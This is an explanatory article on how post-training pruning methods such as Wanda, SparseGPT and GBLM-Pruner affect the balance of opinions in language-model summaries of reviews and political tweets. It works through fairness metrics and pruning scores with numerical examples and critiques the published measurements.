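# How Pruning a Language Model After Training Affects the Fairness of Its Summaries

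## What pruning is and what makes a summary fair

Pruning makes a neural network cheaper to run by setting to zero some of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Opinion summarisation condenses many people's opinions, such as reviews of a product or tweets about an election, into one short text. Shopping sites now show customers summaries written by language models, and anyone running such a model at scale has a reason to want a cheaper one. Engineers usually judge a pruned model by how well it still writes. Until 2025, almost no one had studied whether a pruned model still gives each side of a disagreement its share of the summary.

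In November 2025, Huang, Fayek and Zhang presented *Less Is More?*, the main study of how pruning affects the fairness of summaries, at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. They pruned three open language models of 1.1, 2 and 8 billion weights and compared the summaries of political tweets and product reviews that the models wrote before and after pruning.

### Weights, zeros and patterns of zeros

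Most of a language model consists of matrices, rectangular tables of numbers called weights. Each column belongs to one input signal and each row to one output signal. To compute an output, the model multiplies each input by the weight where the input's column crosses the output's row, then adds up the products. With two inputs, this is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Setting w₂ to zero removes the second input's effect on this output, though that input can still affect other outputs through other rows. Sun, Liu and colleagues noted in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) that about 99% of a large model's weights are in the matrices that pruning methods work on.

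Post-training pruning sets some of a trained model's weights to zero without retraining it afterwards. Older methods retrained the network so that the remaining weights could make up for the missing ones, but retraining a model with billions of weights costs too much for most users. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) removed half the weights of a 175-billion-weight model without retraining it, in about four hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), with almost no loss in its ability to predict text. The sparsity ratio is the share of weights set to zero, so at 40% sparsity, 60% of the weights remain.

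Where a pruning method may place zeros makes a large practical difference. Unstructured pruning can remove any weight, so the zeros are scattered through the matrix. Structured pruning removes whole rows, columns or larger parts of the network, which leaves a smaller but otherwise ordinary model. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise in which two weights in every group of four neighbours must be zero. For example, in the row 0.9, 0.7, −0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.05, −0.2, 0.15, an unstructured method that removes the half with the smallest absolute values keeps the first four weights and drops the last four. A method that follows the 2:4 pattern has to drop 0.7 and 0.6 from the first group and keep −0.2 and 0.15 in the second, although both are smaller in absolute value than 0.7 and 0.6.

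That constraint makes the model worse. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of a test text. A Llama model with 7 billion weights has a perplexity of 5.47 unpruned, 7.79 with half its weights removed freely, and 11.6 with half removed in the 2:4 pattern. When the same pruning method freely removes more weights, perplexity reaches 15.3 with 60% removed and 214.9 with 70% removed, which amounts to a collapse.

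### What pruning saves

The first reason to prune a model is to save memory. Frantar and Alistarh estimate that a model with 175 billion weights takes up at least 320 gigabytes at the usual precision, which requires at least five 80-gigabyte GPUs. A smaller model needs fewer GPUs, runs faster and uses less electricity.

Removing half the weights, however, does not halve the memory or time a model needs. When the zeros are scattered, the program has to store the position of each surviving weight. Lu and colleagues point out that at around 50% sparsity, those positions can take up as much space as the weights themselves, which cancels the saving. Tensor cores, the fastest circuits on modern GPUs, can skip zeros only in the 2:4 pattern. As a result, as of July 2026, every earlier GPU program for multiplying such half-empty matrices ran slower than the standard one, which multiplies the full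 matrix, including the zeros.

Lu and colleagues then built a program that does beat the full matrix, but the gains are modest. At 50% sparsity, it cut the peak memory of a 30-billion-weight model by about 21%. It is faster than the full matrix only while the model is writing, and slower while the model is reading its input. Summarising involves much more reading than writing, so it probably benefits less than most tasks.

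Other patterns and other hardware give larger speed-ups. With 2:4 sparsity, Frantar and Alistarh measured speed-ups of 1.54 to 1.79 times on single layers, against a theoretical maximum of 2. With scattered zeros on an ordinary processor (CPU), their 2.7-billion-weight model ran 1.57 times faster at 40% sparsity, and *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports a speed-up of up to 2.5 times for a 7-billion-weight model at 70%. Even so, LLM Compressor, a common tool for shrinking models, has dropped support for sparse models, including 2:4. Its documentation, vLLM's *What is LLM Compressor?*, cites a lack of hardware support and of user interest. Nearly all the tool's remaining methods quantise the weights, which means storing each one with fewer digits.

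Huang and colleagues used only unstructured pruning, because it gives finer control over which weights are kept. This form tends to damage a model least and is the hardest to turn into savings on a GPU. How 2:4 or structured pruning would affect the same summaries is unknown.

### From a pile of reviews to a summary

The simplest pruning method removes the smallest weights. But a small weight can still matter a great deal if the signal it multiplies is large. Newer methods therefore run a small sample of text, called the calibration set, through the model and measure the signals that reach each weight. These measurements are used to choose which weights to remove, and the model is not trained on the text.

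Frantar and Alistarh used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a general crawl of the web, and found that the benefit of adding more soon levelled off. Huang and colleagues also used 128 items, but each contained 30 political tweets or eight product reviews, the kind of text the model would later summarise. This let them choose calibration text that leaned one way, such as only favourable reviews, and see whether the lean appeared in the summaries.

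Huang and colleagues prompt the model for a summary using a template from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The template starts with the topic, followed by the reviews or tweets, separated by two vertical bars, and ends with a request for "a short text containing the salient information, i.e. a summary". The model then writes the summary in its own words. The prompt contains nothing about balance. Adding a definition of fairness helps a little. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the share of unfair summaries fell from 51% to 47%.

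### A fair share of the summary

Suppose a product has eight reviews, four favourable and four critical, and a model condenses them into five sentences. Four sentences praise the price, look, delivery and easy assembly. The fifth mentions that some buyers had complaints. Every sentence may be true, but the summary gives only one sentence to the critical half of the reviews and leaves out the reasons for the complaints.

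This summary fails the standard of proportional representation, which requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the source. Zhang and colleagues define a fair summary as one that underrepresents no group, and they give a similar real example in which two buyers liked a chair and two did not. GPT-3.5's summary focused on the low price and how well the chair suited home businesses and carers, then added that some people complained of a smell or doubted the quality. It left out the wrong colour, the unstable footrest and the cost of returning the chair.

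Proportional shares are one way to define fairness, and another is to give every group equal space whatever its size. If ninety buyers are happy and ten are unhappy, the unhappy buyers get a tenth of the summary under the first rule and half under the second. A reader might want them to get more than half if they report that the battery catches fire. Huang and colleagues avoid the dispute by testing fairness only on balanced sources, half from each side, where both rules call for an even split. The human raters in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) applied a similar standard, picking whichever of two summaries covered the positive and negative opinions more equally.

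Much of the writing on fairness in AI defines groups by sex, ethnicity or dialect. Huang and colleagues define them by opinion, comparing the left and the right in political tweets, and satisfied and dissatisfied buyers in product reviews. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) makes the same distinction, between work on the social groups behind a text and work on whether a summary covers the opinions in it. The two kinds of group can overlap, since opinions are not spread evenly across a population. But a model could balance praise and criticism perfectly while drawing only on reviews by men, so a finding about one kind of group is weak evidence about the other.

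### What a skewed summary does to people

Readers rely on summaries, often more than they realise. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real Amazon products, each with a review summary edited to be either positive or negative. On a five-point scale, people's opinion of the product moved about 0.64 points towards the summary, and their willingness to buy moved about 0.6 points. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Order mattered most, since summaries had far more influence on people who saw them before any reviews. Yet participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries.

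When the summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews influenced people more. That only helps people who read the reviews, though, and summaries are meant to save them from doing so. The edited summaries were also lopsided throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a milder slant would matter.

Researchers at UC San Diego had 70 people read either original reviews or a model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals, according to TUN's *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds*. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, and the researchers attributed the greater willingness to buy to a positive slant.

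Summaries do not always slant in that direction. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise Amazon reviews of electronics, and the most common change was from positive to neutral. Quan, in *Soft Deception by Design*, found instead that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, especially for badly rated hotels and those with few reviews, where guests most need a warning.

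Omitting opinions also disadvantages the people who hold them. A buyer writes a critical review to warn other buyers or the maker about a fault, and that effort may be wasted if the summary leaves the fault out. In politics, a view that summaries repeatedly underrepresent will look rarer than it is, perhaps even to the people who hold it.

### The same score with a different balance

Pruning is a particular concern because the tests that pruned models usually have to pass do not measure balance. The common scores for a summary are ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases it shares with a human-written reference summary, and BERTScore, which compares the two by meaning. According to Zhang and colleagues, neither can detect unfairness because both measure only similarity to the reference, which may itself be unbalanced.

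Perplexity is an even less direct measure of fairness. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which pruned models lost much of their factual knowledge at 25–30% sparsity while perplexity barely changed. A pruned model may likewise keep its quality scores while representing one side of an argument less.

A model's size is a poor guide to the fairness of its summaries, so a pruned model won't necessarily be less fair just because it has less capacity. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) compares 13 language models on summaries of news from politically opposed sources, and the medium-sized ones were often fairer than the larger ones. Unpruned models can also be unfair. By one of Zhang and colleagues' measures, OpenAI's GPT-4 underrepresented at least one group of reviewers in 74% of its summaries of Amazon reviews. A pruned model is therefore best compared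 with the same model before pruning, and pruning could make its summaries either more or less fair.

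## How the fairness of a summary is measured

Researchers score a summary for fairness by finding what share of it comes from each side and comparing those shares with the shares in the source. Finding the shares is harder than comparing them because the model writes in its own words. A sentence such as "buyers praise the low price" has no single author, so a person or a program has to decide whose opinion it reflects.

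### Assigning the text to sides

One approach is to train a classifier, a small model that assigns a label to a sentence. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, trained one on tweets about American politics. They left out neutral tweets, so the classifier labels every sentence left or right, even one that only reports that people are discussing the election. Its accuracy on test tweets was 91.6%.

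For their pruning study, Huang and colleagues reused this classifier and added one for reviews that is 93% accurate. The review classifier predicts a star rating. One or two stars count as negative and three to five as positive, so a lukewarm sentence counts as positive.

Some sentences contain two opinions, such as "the chair is cheap but it smells". In the 2024 study, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT break such sentences into single statements before classifying them. The pruning study uses an ordinary sentence splitter, which leaves the sentence whole, so both opinions get a single label.

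Zhang and colleagues do without a classifier and compare the summary directly with what each side wrote. Their simplest version works word by word. If "smell" appears only in the critical reviews, it counts towards the critical side, while "chair" appears in both and counts towards both. Two other versions use language models to compare by meaning. BERTScore measures how similar the summary is to each side's text, and BARTScore measures how well the summary follows from it. A formula then turns the sides' scores into shares that add up to one:

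share of side k = exp(score of k ÷ 0.1) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ 0.1) over all sides

The 0.1 is the temperature, which controls how strongly a difference in scores affects the shares. With two sides, a gap of 0.04 between the scores gives shares of about 60% and 40%. At a temperature of 1, the same gap would give 51% and 49%. How unfair a summary looks therefore depends heavily on the temperature.

The three versions of the measure often disagree. Zhang and colleagues found that 22% of GPT-3.5's summaries of Yelp reviews were unfair by word matching, 34% by BERTScore and 60% by BARTScore. Huang and colleagues use the average of the three. That average may not be close to the true value, so comparing two models is safer than relying on either model's score alone.

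### From shares to scores

In an appendix to the pruning study, Huang and colleagues print two summaries of a balanced set of reviews for a refillable coffee cup. By their count, Summary A has one favourable sentence and four critical ones, while Summary B has three favourable and four critical. They print no scores, but the sentence counts show how the measures work.

Statistical parity difference (SPD) is the simplest measure. For a balanced source, it is the summary's favourable share minus its critical share, so it runs from −1 for an entirely critical summary to 1 for an entirely favourable one. Summary A scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

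The unfair error rate (UER) measures how far the groups fall short of their shares in the source:

UER = average over groups of max(0, source share − summary share)

In Summary A, favourable opinions fall short of their share by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Critical opinions have more than their share, so their shortfall is counted as 0. The average shortfall is 0.15.

The binary unfair rate (BUR) is the share of summaries that fail a fairness test. A summary fails if any group's share of it is less than 0.8 times that group's share of the source. If the source is split evenly between two groups, each group needs at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the summary.

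| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable and critical sentences | 1 and 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Favourable share | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| SPD | −0.60 | −0.14 |
| UER | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| Result at a tolerance of 0.8 | unfair | fair |

Zhang and colleagues support their choice of 0.8 by citing a handbook on employment testing, a field in which four fifths is a common threshold for suspecting discrimination. They suggest 0.8 or higher for politics and accept a looser standard for product reviews. They also define a measure that averages BUR over many tolerances, but the pruning study does not use it, so all of the study's pass rates depend on the single threshold of 0.8.

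Summary B passes only narrowly. One of its four critical sentences is really two: "I don't like it. Maybe I'm not using it right." If they are counted separately, the summary has five critical sentences, its favourable share falls to 37.5%, and it fails. Counting whole sentences also means that a three-sentence summary of a balanced source can never pass, because its best possible split is one third to two thirds. In practice, Huang and colleagues use the classifier only for SPD and calculate BUR and UER by matching, where the shares can take any value.

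BUR also depends on the number of groups, since each one is another chance for a summary to fail. GPT-4's failure rate of 74% on Amazon reviews came from a test with five groups, one for each star rating, so it isn't directly comparable to a rate for two groups.

### When the source is uneven

With an uneven source, proportional and equal representation set different targets for the formulas.

The choice between proportional and equal representation can change whether a summary counts as fair. In the 2024 study, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models sets of tweets that were 75% right-leaning. The score they report for GPT-2 Large implies that its summaries were about 46% right-leaning on average. A summary with that split fails under proportional representation, which here requires at least 0.8 × 75% = 60% right-leaning content, but passes under equal representation, which requires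 only 0.8 × 50% = 40%.

The same model split its summaries almost exactly evenly when the source was balanced, so a test on balanced sources alone would have missed the problem. All nine models underrepresented the right when most of the tweets came from the right. Real product pages are seldom balanced, so a pruned model that looks fair on the pruning study's balanced sources could still summarize real pages unfairly.

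Huang and colleagues balance the source by choosing equal numbers of reviews from each side, but Zhang and colleagues define a group's share of the source by its share of the words. If the numbers are equal but the critical reviews are twice as long as the favourable ones, a fair summary is two-thirds critical under BUR and UER but evenly split under SPD.

### A change of scale in the published SPD scores

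The 2024 study defines its measure, "Second-order SPD", so that it also works for uneven sources:

Second-order SPD = [(left − right in the source) − (left − right in the summary)] ÷ 2

A negative value means the summary leans further left than the source. For a balanced source, the formula gives half the simple difference between the sides, so the absolute value of Summary A's score would be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

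The pruning study uses both scales. In its main SPD table, Gemma, which has 2 billion weights, scores 0.785 on reviews before pruning. This score is the undivided difference, and it means that about 89% of the average summary came from one side. A separate table of raw scores for pruned models mostly uses the halved scale, where the same slant would be about 0.39.

In places, Huang and colleagues appear to have subtracted a halved score from one that was not halved. The clearest cases involve high gradient low activation pruning (HGLA), the method they propose. After HGLA removed 10% of Gemma's weights, the raw review scores were nearly the same, at −0.399 with one-sided calibration text and −0.406 with balanced text. Yet the main table reports a change of −0.013 (slightly less fair) with one-sided text and an improvement of 0.378 with balanced text. The first figure is 0.785 minus twice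 0.399, while the second is 0.785 minus 0.406, without the doubling. Almost all of the 0.378 improvement therefore seems to come from the difference in scale.

The signs of the review scores are also confusing. Huang and colleagues write that a positive score means a favourable slant and that models tend to slant this way, but all their raw review scores are negative. The 2024 formula would give negative scores for a favourable slant if favourable reviews took the place of the left. The size of a review score is therefore easier to interpret than its sign.

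### Second-order fairness with two groups

The fourth measure in the pruning study, second-order fairness (SOF), is meant to show whether some groups bear more of the unfairness than others. Zhang and colleagues define it as the average distance between each group's shortfall and the mean shortfall.

With exactly two groups, this formula always gives the same number as UER. The two shares add up to one, so only one group can fall short. If its shortfall is d, the other group's is 0, and the mean, which is UER, is d ÷ 2. Each shortfall lies d ÷ 2 from that mean, so SOF is also d ÷ 2. For Summary A, both measures are 0.15. SOF should therefore add no information to UER when comparing left with right, or favourable with critical.

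The numbers Zhang and colleagues published do not fit the formula. In a test with two groups, men and women tweeting about the allergy drug Claritin, they report a UER of 7.53 and an SOF of 0.17. They may have averaged each group's shortfall over all the summaries before measuring the spread. That would give a small spread, since the summaries underrepresented men and women about equally often.

Huang and colleagues instead describe SOF as a variance. For two groups, that would be the square of UER, so SOF would still add no information about individual summaries. They calculated SOF with code released by Zhang's team, and in their results the two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. In one comparison, pruning improved the UER of TinyLlama, their smallest model, by 0.013 but worsened its SOF by 0.012. Under the printed formula, the two changes should be identical. SOF deserves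 little weight until someone establishes what the code calculates.

They also depart from the original definition of BUR by describing it as the ratio of fair summaries to all summaries. A higher value would then be fairer, but they treat a lower value as fairer, as in the original definition, so their figures make sense only as the share of unfair summaries.

### Checking the matching against people

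Zhang and colleagues tested the matching measures on PerspectiveSumm, a set of about 7,800 source texts from six existing datasets. It covers tweets about Claritin and the 2016 American election, reviews from Yelp and Amazon, arguments before the US Supreme Court, and public debates. The groups range from men and women to individual speakers in a debate.

They first tested the matching on summaries already known to be lopsided or balanced. For 100 sets of Claritin tweets, they replaced the summary with five tweets by men, and then with a selection that kept the source's proportions of men and women. All three versions of the matching clearly separated the lopsided summaries from the balanced ones. Word matching rated the lopsided summaries as less unfair than the other two versions did, because men and women use many of the same words.

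Four annotators broke real summaries into single facts and traced each fact to the group whose text supported it, using 50 examples from three of the datasets. On the Claritin summaries, the shares from BARTScore agreed closely with the annotators' shares, with a correlation of about 0.91. But this test is partly circular, because the team had chosen the temperature of 0.1 because it fitted the human counts.

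A pruning study also needs the measures to rank similar models correctly, and the evidence that they can do this is weaker. By the annotators' counts, 15% of the Yelp summaries by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, were unfair, compared with 42% for GPT-3.5. The automatic measures gave 43% and 39%, which reverses the order. The annotators had only 20 Yelp examples, so chance may explain part of the disagreement. Still, a pruned model and its original are probably more alike than these two models, and the differences in fairness between them are often smaller.

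### Classifier mistakes

The two classifiers misclassify about one text in thirteen. Those error rates come from tweets and reviews that people wrote, and they could be higher on a model's sentences.

If the classifier mislabels left-leaning and right-leaning sentences at the same rate, every slant looks smaller than it is. With an error rate of 8%, a true SPD of −0.60 would come out at about −0.50 on average. This does little harm to a comparison between two models. Unequal error rates are worse. A classifier that mislabels 10% of left-leaning sentences and 6% of right-leaning ones would make an even summary look slightly right-leaning, with an SPD of 0.04. Pruning could also change the error rate, since a damaged model may write repetitive or broken sentences unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

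SPD is very rough for a single summary, so it is useful only as an average over many summaries. One mislabelled sentence out of five changes the score by 0.4, and if 8% of sentences are mislabelled, about a third of five-sentence summaries contain at least one mistake.

### Averages that hide unfairness

Averaging SPD creates another problem because positive and negative scores cancel out. If a model writes 50 summaries with an SPD of −0.6 and 50 with an SPD of 0.6, its average is zero, although every summary is lopsided. Huang and colleagues averaged signed scores in 2024, and the figures in the pruning study are consistent with the same method. If pruning made a model's slant vary in direction instead of staying consistent, its average SPD would improve even if the individual summaries were no fairer.

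BUR and UER avoid this because they count each summary's shortfall, whichever side it affects. But a high BUR does not prove that a model favours one side. If a model chose the side of each sentence by tossing a coin, it would have no preference, yet 37.5% of its five-sentence summaries would split 4–1 or 5–0 and fail. SPD is better for detecting a consistent slant, while BUR and UER are better for measuring how often summaries are unbalanced.

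### Balanced but useless

None of the four measures would penalise the summary "Some buyers liked it and others did not", which is perfectly balanced but tells a shopper almost nothing. The coffee-cup summaries have similar problems. Summary A says the cup is great for people who want to use their own coffee, and later says it is unsuitable for them. Summary B, the fairer one, reads like pieces of reviews pasted together and still contains the double bars that separated the reviews in the prompt.

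This matters for pruning because a summary that has lost its content can score as fairer on BUR and UER. If a pruned model relied on common words that both sides use, word matching would count those words towards both sides, and the shares would move towards an even split.

A summary can be balanced without being informative, so Huang and colleagues also measure quality with ROUGE and BERTScore. They limit the fairness comparison to 40% sparsity because most pruning methods damaged the summaries at 50%. However, they measure quality and fairness on different sources, since the fairness sets have no human-written summaries to compare with. A good average quality score therefore doesn't show that the summaries that became more balanced were still informative.

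### How much is chance

Huang and colleagues describe fairness test sets of 100 collections of tweets or reviews. If a model fails on about half of 100 summaries, the standard error of its BUR is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.05. Another 100 collections of the same kind could easily give a rate 5 percentage points higher or lower, and would occasionally differ by 10.

Comparing two models on the same collections reduces the noise, because an unusually difficult collection affects both. Suppose that after pruning, 12 of the 100 summaries become fair and 8 become unfair. BUR then improves by 0.04, with a standard error of about 0.045, compared with about 0.07 if each model had a separate test set. The improvement is smaller than its standard error even in the paired comparison, so it could be due to chance.

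The tweet results may come from fewer than 100 collections. Every BUR change Huang and colleagues report for tweets is a multiple of 1/150, allowing for rounding. Fifty summaries scored by three kinds of matching would produce steps of that size, whereas 100 summaries would produce steps half as large. The review results move in steps of about 1/900, which would fit 300 summaries. If these inferences are right, the standard error of a BUR near one half is about 0.07 for tweets and 0.03 for reviews. Many of the published changes are smaller than these standard errors.

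### What readers consider fair

The measures assume that readers care about each side's share of a summary. Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness for Whom?*, tested this assumption with six people aged 18 to 30. The participants read 50 tweets about the 2016 American election and 50 about the MeToo movement, then judged 15-tweet summaries that ranged from balanced to completely one-sided. The researchers did not tell them who had written the tweets.

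For the election, most readers called the summaries with an uneven balance between the parties very unfair and those with an even balance very fair. For MeToo, where the groups were male and female authors, the readers' judgements had no relation to the balance. The readers apparently couldn't tell an author's sex from the text, and they judged each summary by how well it covered the different opinions.

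This supports the pruning study's decision to define groups by opinion, which readers can see. Readers also noticed individual opinions within each side, which SPD, BUR and UER miss. If a summary's three critical sentences all complain about the smell, the critical side gets its full share, but the complaints about the footrest and the colour are left out.

Shandilya and colleagues built a measure of fairness from individual opinions. Readers listed every distinct opinion in the tweets and rated how well each summary represented it. The researchers then calculated how unequal the ratings were, using the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. This score correlated with the share of readers who called a summary very unfair, with coefficients between 0.74 and 0.94. The same six people gave both the ratings and the fairness judgments, which probably raised the correlation.

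ROUGE did worse. Its scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 with the share of people who called a summary very fair. It scored a summary with twelve pro-Republican tweets and no pro-Democratic ones about the same as one with six of each. When Huang and colleagues later had people compare summaries from differently pruned models, they also asked those people to start by listing the distinct opinions.

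### Fairness to the people described

All these measures concern fairness to the people whose opinions go into a summary. A summary can also be unfair to the people it describes, which requires a different test. For example, to test a model that summarises the care records of people who need long-term help, a researcher could copy each record, change only the person's gender in the copy, and have the model summarise both versions. A fair model should describe the same needs in the same way.

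If summaries of care records played down women's health problems, a care service might underestimate what those women need. SPD, BUR and UER would not detect this bias because a care record has no opposing sides. The swapping test would not detect a model that drops half the complaints from every set of reviews, whoever wrote them.

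## How pruning methods decide which weights to remove

Pruning methods give each weight a score that estimates how much damage its removal would do, then remove the weights with the lowest scores. Trying every combination and keeping the model that writes best would be the surest method, but it would take far too long. There are 70 ways to remove four weights from a set of eight, and a single matrix in a large model has millions of weights. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) describes such scores as low-compute substitutes for a full test.

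Huang and colleagues ran four existing methods alongside their own: magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT and GBLM-Pruner. The invented layer below shows how they differ. It has four inputs and two outputs, and each method must remove four of the layer's eight weights. The calibration text is four tokens long and comes from reviews full of praise.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
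| Weight for output 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Weight for output 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Activation at token 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Activation at token 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Activation at token 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation at token 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Norm of the activations | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The norm measures how strong an input is over the whole text. It is the square root of the sum of its squared activations, so for input 3 it is √(4² + 3²) = 5.

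### Magnitude pruning

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value and needs no calibration text. It usually compares all the weights in a matrix, removes the smallest and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, it removes the weights 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

Magnitude pruning works well on small image-recognition networks but badly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh found that a model with 175 billion weights stayed accurate only when magnitude pruning removed no more than 10% of them, and that its accuracy collapsed beyond 30%. At 50%, its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000.

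Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the activations. In models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few inputs are about 100 times as large as the typical one, and magnitude pruning does not factor them in. The example shows a mild version of this problem, since removing the weights 0.3 and 0.5 disconnects output 1 from its two strongest inputs. This changes output 1 by 3.5 at token 1 and by 1.5 at token 2, and the squared changes add up to 14.5.

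Huang and colleagues dropped magnitude pruning before comparing fairness because it damaged the summaries too much.

### Wanda

Wanda, the method that Sun and colleagues introduced, multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input:

score = |weight| × norm of the input's activations

For output 1, the scores are 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 1.2, so Wanda removes the weights 1.0 and −0.6, which have the lowest scores. The weight 1.0 is the largest in the matrix, but its input is so weak that removing it changes the output little. The squared change in output 1 is 2.44, compared with 14.5 for magnitude pruning. Wanda does not adjust the remaining weights.

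Wanda also compares weights only within a row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama model, perplexity was 7.95 if Wanda compared scores across the whole matrix and 7.26 if it compared them within rows. The same change improved perplexity under magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 13.41. Image classifiers showed no such benefit, so the pattern may be specific to language models.

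Wanda prunes the model from the first layer to the last. After pruning each layer, it measures the activations that the pruned layer passes on, so the scores for later layers reflect the earlier pruning. It needs only one pass of the calibration text through the model. Computing the scores for the 7-billion-weight model took about half a second, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

### SparseGPT

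Frantar and Alistarh designed SparseGPT to keep each layer's outputs on the calibration text as close as possible to the originals. If W is the original matrix, Ŵ the pruned one and X the activations, the aim is to minimise

‖WX − ŴX‖²

which is the sum of the squared changes in all outputs over all tokens. Unlike Wanda, SparseGPT may change the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones. Its score estimates the error that would remain after this correction:

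score = weight² ÷ [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how strong each input is and how much each pair of inputs overlaps. SparseGPT computes the entry for two inputs by multiplying their activations at each token and adding up the products. It also adds a small constant along the diagonal to keep the calculation stable. The score for a weight on input j uses the jth diagonal entry of the inverse matrix, H⁻¹.

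If the inputs don't overlap, dividing by that entry amounts to multiplying by the input's squared norm, so SparseGPT's score is the square of Wanda's. If they do overlap, the score is lower because the other inputs can replace part of the missing signal. Sun and colleagues derived Wanda's score from SparseGPT's by ignoring the overlaps and the small constant.

In the example, inputs 2 and 3 are both active at token 1. Input 3 can reproduce 16 of the 25 units in input 2's squared norm, which leaves 9. The weight of 0.3 therefore has a score of 0.3² × 9 = 0.81 instead of 2.25. The scores for output 1 are 1.0, 0.81, 2.25 and 1.44, and those for output 2 are 0.04, 7.29, 5.76 and 0.09. SparseGPT removes the weights with the four lowest scores, which are 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15.

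It then raises the weight on input 3 from 0.5 to 0.74 to make up for the loss of input 2. This correction reduces the squared change in output 1 from 3.25 to 1.81, the smallest of any method here. The choice of weights makes sense only with the correction, because without it the change would be larger than Wanda's 2.44.

The real program takes some shortcuts. Each row keeps different weights, so an exact correction would need a separate matrix inversion for every row. Frantar and Alistarh instead work through the columns from left to right and adjust only the weights further right to compensate for the error, so that all rows can share the same inversions. They choose which weights to remove in blocks of 128 columns, comparing scores across all the rows in a block. In the example, working from left to right raises the scores for input 3 but does not change which weights are removed.

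The correction helps more when more weights are removed. When Sun and colleagues added a similar correction to Wanda at 50% sparsity, perplexity rose slightly, from 7.26 to 7.32. At 70%, it fell from 84.5 to 29.65. The fairness comparison stops at 40% sparsity, where the correction probably does little for overall quality but still gives the calibration text more influence over the pruned model. According to *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026), the text affects only which weights Wanda removes, but in SparseGPT it also affects the values of the weights that remain.

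### GBLM-Pruner

Wanda and SparseGPT assess each layer separately, but a change of the same size can matter a great deal in one layer and hardly at all in another. *Beyond Size* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds gradients, which depend on the whole model. A weight's gradient measures how strongly a small change in that weight would alter the model's loss, here its error in predicting each next token of the calibration text. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

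The method has two versions, which Huang and colleagues call GBLM-Gradient and GBLM-Pruner:

GBLM-Gradient score = |weight| × norm of the gradients

GBLM-Pruner score = Wanda's score + 100 × GBLM-Gradient score

Both methods compare weights within rows and leave the surviving weights unchanged. The norm combines the gradients from the calibration passages. Adding the gradients up instead gives a much worse perplexity, 119.72 rather than 7.09, for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model at 50% sparsity. This is probably because a weight's gradient is positive in some passages and negative in others, so the sum can be close to zero even for a weight that matters in all of them.

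Suppose the gradients for output 1 are 0.010, 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002. GBLM-Gradient then gives the weights scores of 0.010, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.0012, and removes the weights 0.5 and −0.6. GBLM-Pruner multiplies these scores by 100 and adds Wanda's scores. The totals are 2.0, 1.8, 2.7 and 1.32, so it removes 0.3 and −0.6. For output 2, with gradients of 0.005, 0.005, 0.005 and 0.004, both versions remove 0.2 and 0.15.

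The factor of 100 compensates for gradients being much smaller than activations. Das and colleagues chose it by testing several values on Llama 2. Huang and colleagues used the same factor for TinyLlama, Gemma and Llama 3. The size of the gradients relative to the activations may be different in these models, so the balance between the two parts of the score could also vary.

The score also comes as much from trial and error as from theory. Das and colleagues derived a formula that subtracts the gradient term from the activation term. When they replaced the signed gradients with norms, keeping the minus sign gave a perplexity above 9,000, while a plus sign gave about 6.9. They used the plus sign in the final score and also dropped a square from the activation term.

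### Five methods, five choices

All five methods remove the weights 0.2 and 0.15 from output 2, because those weights are small and their inputs are weak. For output 1, each method removes a different pair.

| Method | Removed from output 1 | Squared change in output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 0.3 and 0.5 | 14.5 |
| Wanda | 1.0 and −0.6 | 2.44 |
| SparseGPT | 1.0 and 0.3 | 1.81 |
| GBLM-Gradient | 0.5 and −0.6 | 7.69 |
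| GBLM-Pruner | 0.3 and −0.6 | 3.69 |

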